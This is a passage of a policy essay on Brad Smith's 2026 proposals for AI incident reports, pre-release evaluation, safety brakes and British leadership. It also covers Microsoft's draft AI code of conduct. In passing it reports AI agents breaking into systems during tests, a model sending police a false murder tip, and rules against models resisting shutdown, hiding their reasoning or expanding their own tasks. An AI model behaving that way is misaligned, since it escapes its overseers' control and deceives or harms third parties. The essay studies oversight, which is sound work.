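Some laws, including those in the EU, California and New York, already require incident reports, but the reports go to the authorities. California counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that hurts nobody might not qualify. Smith's proposal would help to fill this gap.

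It would still depend on the developer noticing what its agents had done and admitting it. The company also has to decide which events are serious enough to report. Constantin mentions that an Anthropic model sent the police a false murder tip during testing. The police had good reason to want to know about this, even though no computer was broken into. A law limited to break-ins would leave such cases to the company's discretion.

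### Is approval before release a licence?

The press accounts differ on how far Smith went. Constantin writes that he raised the issue of "whether" government evaluators should approve frontier models before release, though the summary above the article says he wants them to. The Jerusalem Post's *AI is less regulated than a carton of milk, Microsoft president warns*, which carries a Reuters report, refers to independent evaluators who could vet new developments. None of these accounts quotes him asking for a licence.

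A testing requirement amounts to licensing, whatever the law calls it, if developers may not release a model until the evaluators approve it, but not if they can release it regardless of the result. The agreements that Microsoft signed with the American and British institutes in May 2026 are weaker than either arrangement, because the testing is voluntary.

Smith's examples suggest different answers. Regulators must approve an airliner's design before it carries passengers, which is licensing. American dairies generally need a permit and undergo inspections, but nobody approves each new batch of milk. In the EU, a washing machine's manufacturer usually declares for itself that the machine meets the safety standards. Smith compared AI to all three to show that it has too few rules. The aircraft comparison is closest to his proposal because it involves official approval of a new product. If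 Smith meant "sign-off" literally, he was again asking for a model licence, though a narrower one than in 2023.

| | May 2023 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Highly capable models, by compute and later by capability | Frontier models, with no reported threshold |
| Before training | Notice to the agency | Nothing reported |
| Before release | Tests and a licence from a new agency | Government evaluation, perhaps with a power to refuse |
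| After release | Monitoring by the developer | Incident reports |
| Safety brake | Critical infrastructure | Critical infrastructure and autonomous devices |
| Who holds the brake | Infrastructure operator and data centre | Model company and cloud operator |
| Data centres | Licence, security and customer checks | Brake; no licence reported |
| Incidents | Licensed developers tell the government | Companies file reports by law and tell victims |

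The missing rules on training matter because the summer's break-ins happened during tests, before a rule about release would apply. Even a strict evaluator could not have used such a rule to prevent them. Governments would also need standards for how developers isolate a model while testing it, and a right to check that developers follow them. The data-centre licence of 2023 could have included such standards. Nadella's request for common containment technologies would meet part of this need, but through industry standards rather than a licence.

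Approval before release also has limits once customers start using an agent. Microsoft itself explained why in September, when it revised its internal Responsible AI Standard. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks*, the company said an agent's risks can change as it interacts with users and other systems, so that it needs continuous oversight rather than a single review before release. Microsoft now puts more weight on:

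- giving agents identities, so that others can tell which one did something
- limiting the tools that each agent may use
- monitoring its actions.

It also applies some of its strictest measures to AI systems with significant uses in cybersecurity.

An approval that the government could later suspend would fit this reasoning better than a one-time decision. The 2023 blueprint followed such a model, combining the licence with monitoring after release. Smith's incident reports could provide some of the information needed for this, but only if the evaluators had the power to reopen a case. He does not seem to have said whether they would have that power.

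### Why Britain?

Smith wanted Britain to lead because its AI Security Institute, he said, had the world's strongest technical capability for testing AI models. He also thought Britain had an advantage because officials in Washington saw London differently from Brussels, where the EU had already passed a detailed AI law.

The institute is a strong candidate for writing the tests because it already coordinates the international network of such bodies. But it gets access to models before release only through voluntary agreements with their developers, and no British law lets it block a release. Smith was therefore recommending Britain as the leader on binding rules before it had any of its own for these models. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that the government would consider regulating advanced models if the current system proved insufficient.

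Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the institute, now advises both Microsoft and Anthropic, as was mentioned on Smith's podcast, Tools and Weapons, when Sunak was a guest. This connection is a weak reason to doubt Smith's judgement, because Sunak no longer leads the government and the institute's technical reputation does not depend on him. Still, anyone who gives the institute power over these two companies' models should know about it.

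Smith seems to want common rules that national governments enforce, with Britain developing them first. These "global" rules do not appear to require a new international body. In Brussels in June 2023 he had suggested agencies modelled on ICAO, but the accounts of his October 2026 interviews mention nothing similar. His 2026 position is closer to Microsoft's 2024 plan for a network of safety institutes. Parliament could pass a law that other countries copy, or other governments could make the institute's tests compulsory under their own laws.

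Britain would have trouble using its market to impose its rules the way the United States has in aviation. A developer that disliked a British test could release its model elsewhere first and in Britain later. The rules would have much more effect if the United States adopted them too, since many of the leading developers are based there. Smith's remark about Washington is therefore central to his plan, but the accord signed two weeks earlier showed that the administration still publicly preferred self-regulation.

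Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argued in December that Britain could use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against losing control of increasingly powerful AI, but would need the support of the United States and China. The G20 includes both countries, unlike the network of institutes. But the G20 works by consensus, so a British proposal for compulsory approval could easily end up as a general statement. The narrower duty to tell foreign victims about a break-in might be a more realistic start, because every government would want to receive such warnings.

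### Other companies and motives

The other large developers do not seem to have answered Smith's proposals directly. Sunil contrasts the proposals with the position of Sam Altman, who had recently argued for light regulation and said the benefits of AI justified accepting some risks, though not catastrophic ones, including a serious loss of control. Altman had called for licensing before Microsoft did, but by October 2026 Smith was asking for more government control than Altman was.

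The Jerusalem Post mentions critics' suspicions that executives who wanted to slow AI development hoped to protect their lead, head off a harsher response from governments or cut their spending. Smith asked for rules, not a slowdown, but the first two suspicions could apply to him too. Government evaluation is easier for a company that already works with the American and British institutes. Clear rules would also reassure the foreign customers Microsoft worried about in July.

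On the other hand, Smith's plan would impose new duties on Microsoft. The company would have to maintain safety brakes in its cloud, which is one of the largest, and evaluators could delay the frontier models it is building. Smith was also publicly contradicting the president's preference for self-policing. This is stronger evidence of conviction than his support for building permits in 2025, though it doesn't prove that he was disinterested.

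### Suleyman at Microsoft

Before he joined Microsoft, Mustafa Suleyman wanted governments to license powerful AI. In September 2023, Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) described him as trying to persuade Washington and Silicon Valley that this was necessary for human survival. He called his goal "containment", meaning keeping AI under human control. A month later, he and Eric Schmidt proposed the panel modelled on the IPCC.

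As head of Microsoft AI, Suleyman now writes mainly about how companies should build their models. He calls his programme "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that remains under human control and serves people. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that his division published a 37-page draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on 14 September 2026. In Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Suleyman described the draft as a constitution of sorts for Microsoft's future models.

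Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. They also may not expand their own tasks or pursue goals that people have not given them. 杨 (2026), in *微软 AI 行为准则*, a report for the Chinese site DoNews, adds that Microsoft would give up some of a model's capability or autonomy to keep it controllable. Neither users nor business customers could override certain limits, such as those on weapons that cause mass harm.

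Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of public comment and planned a revised version by the end of the year, for models developed from 2027. It had not used the draft to train its existing models. The code resembles the safety brake in its aim, but it binds only Microsoft, and the company can rewrite it. In these accounts, Suleyman does not ask governments for anything. He said development could go more slowly if control required it, but he can make that choice only for his own division.

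His website still carries *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, along with a newer essay, *AI Containment: 10 practical steps*. The newer essay's summary says that this was the year when agents "started testing the walls". It presents "provable verification" as the way to turn containment into an engineering discipline. In 2023, Microsoft had already asked for "provable" human control of infrastructure systems.

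The UN's scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report continue the idea of an IPCC for AI, although there is little sign that Suleyman still campaigns for it. A scientific panel can review the evidence on whether containment methods work in general, but it cannot verify that a particular developer has used them properly. For that, a government needs inspectors or accredited assessors who can examine the developer's systems.
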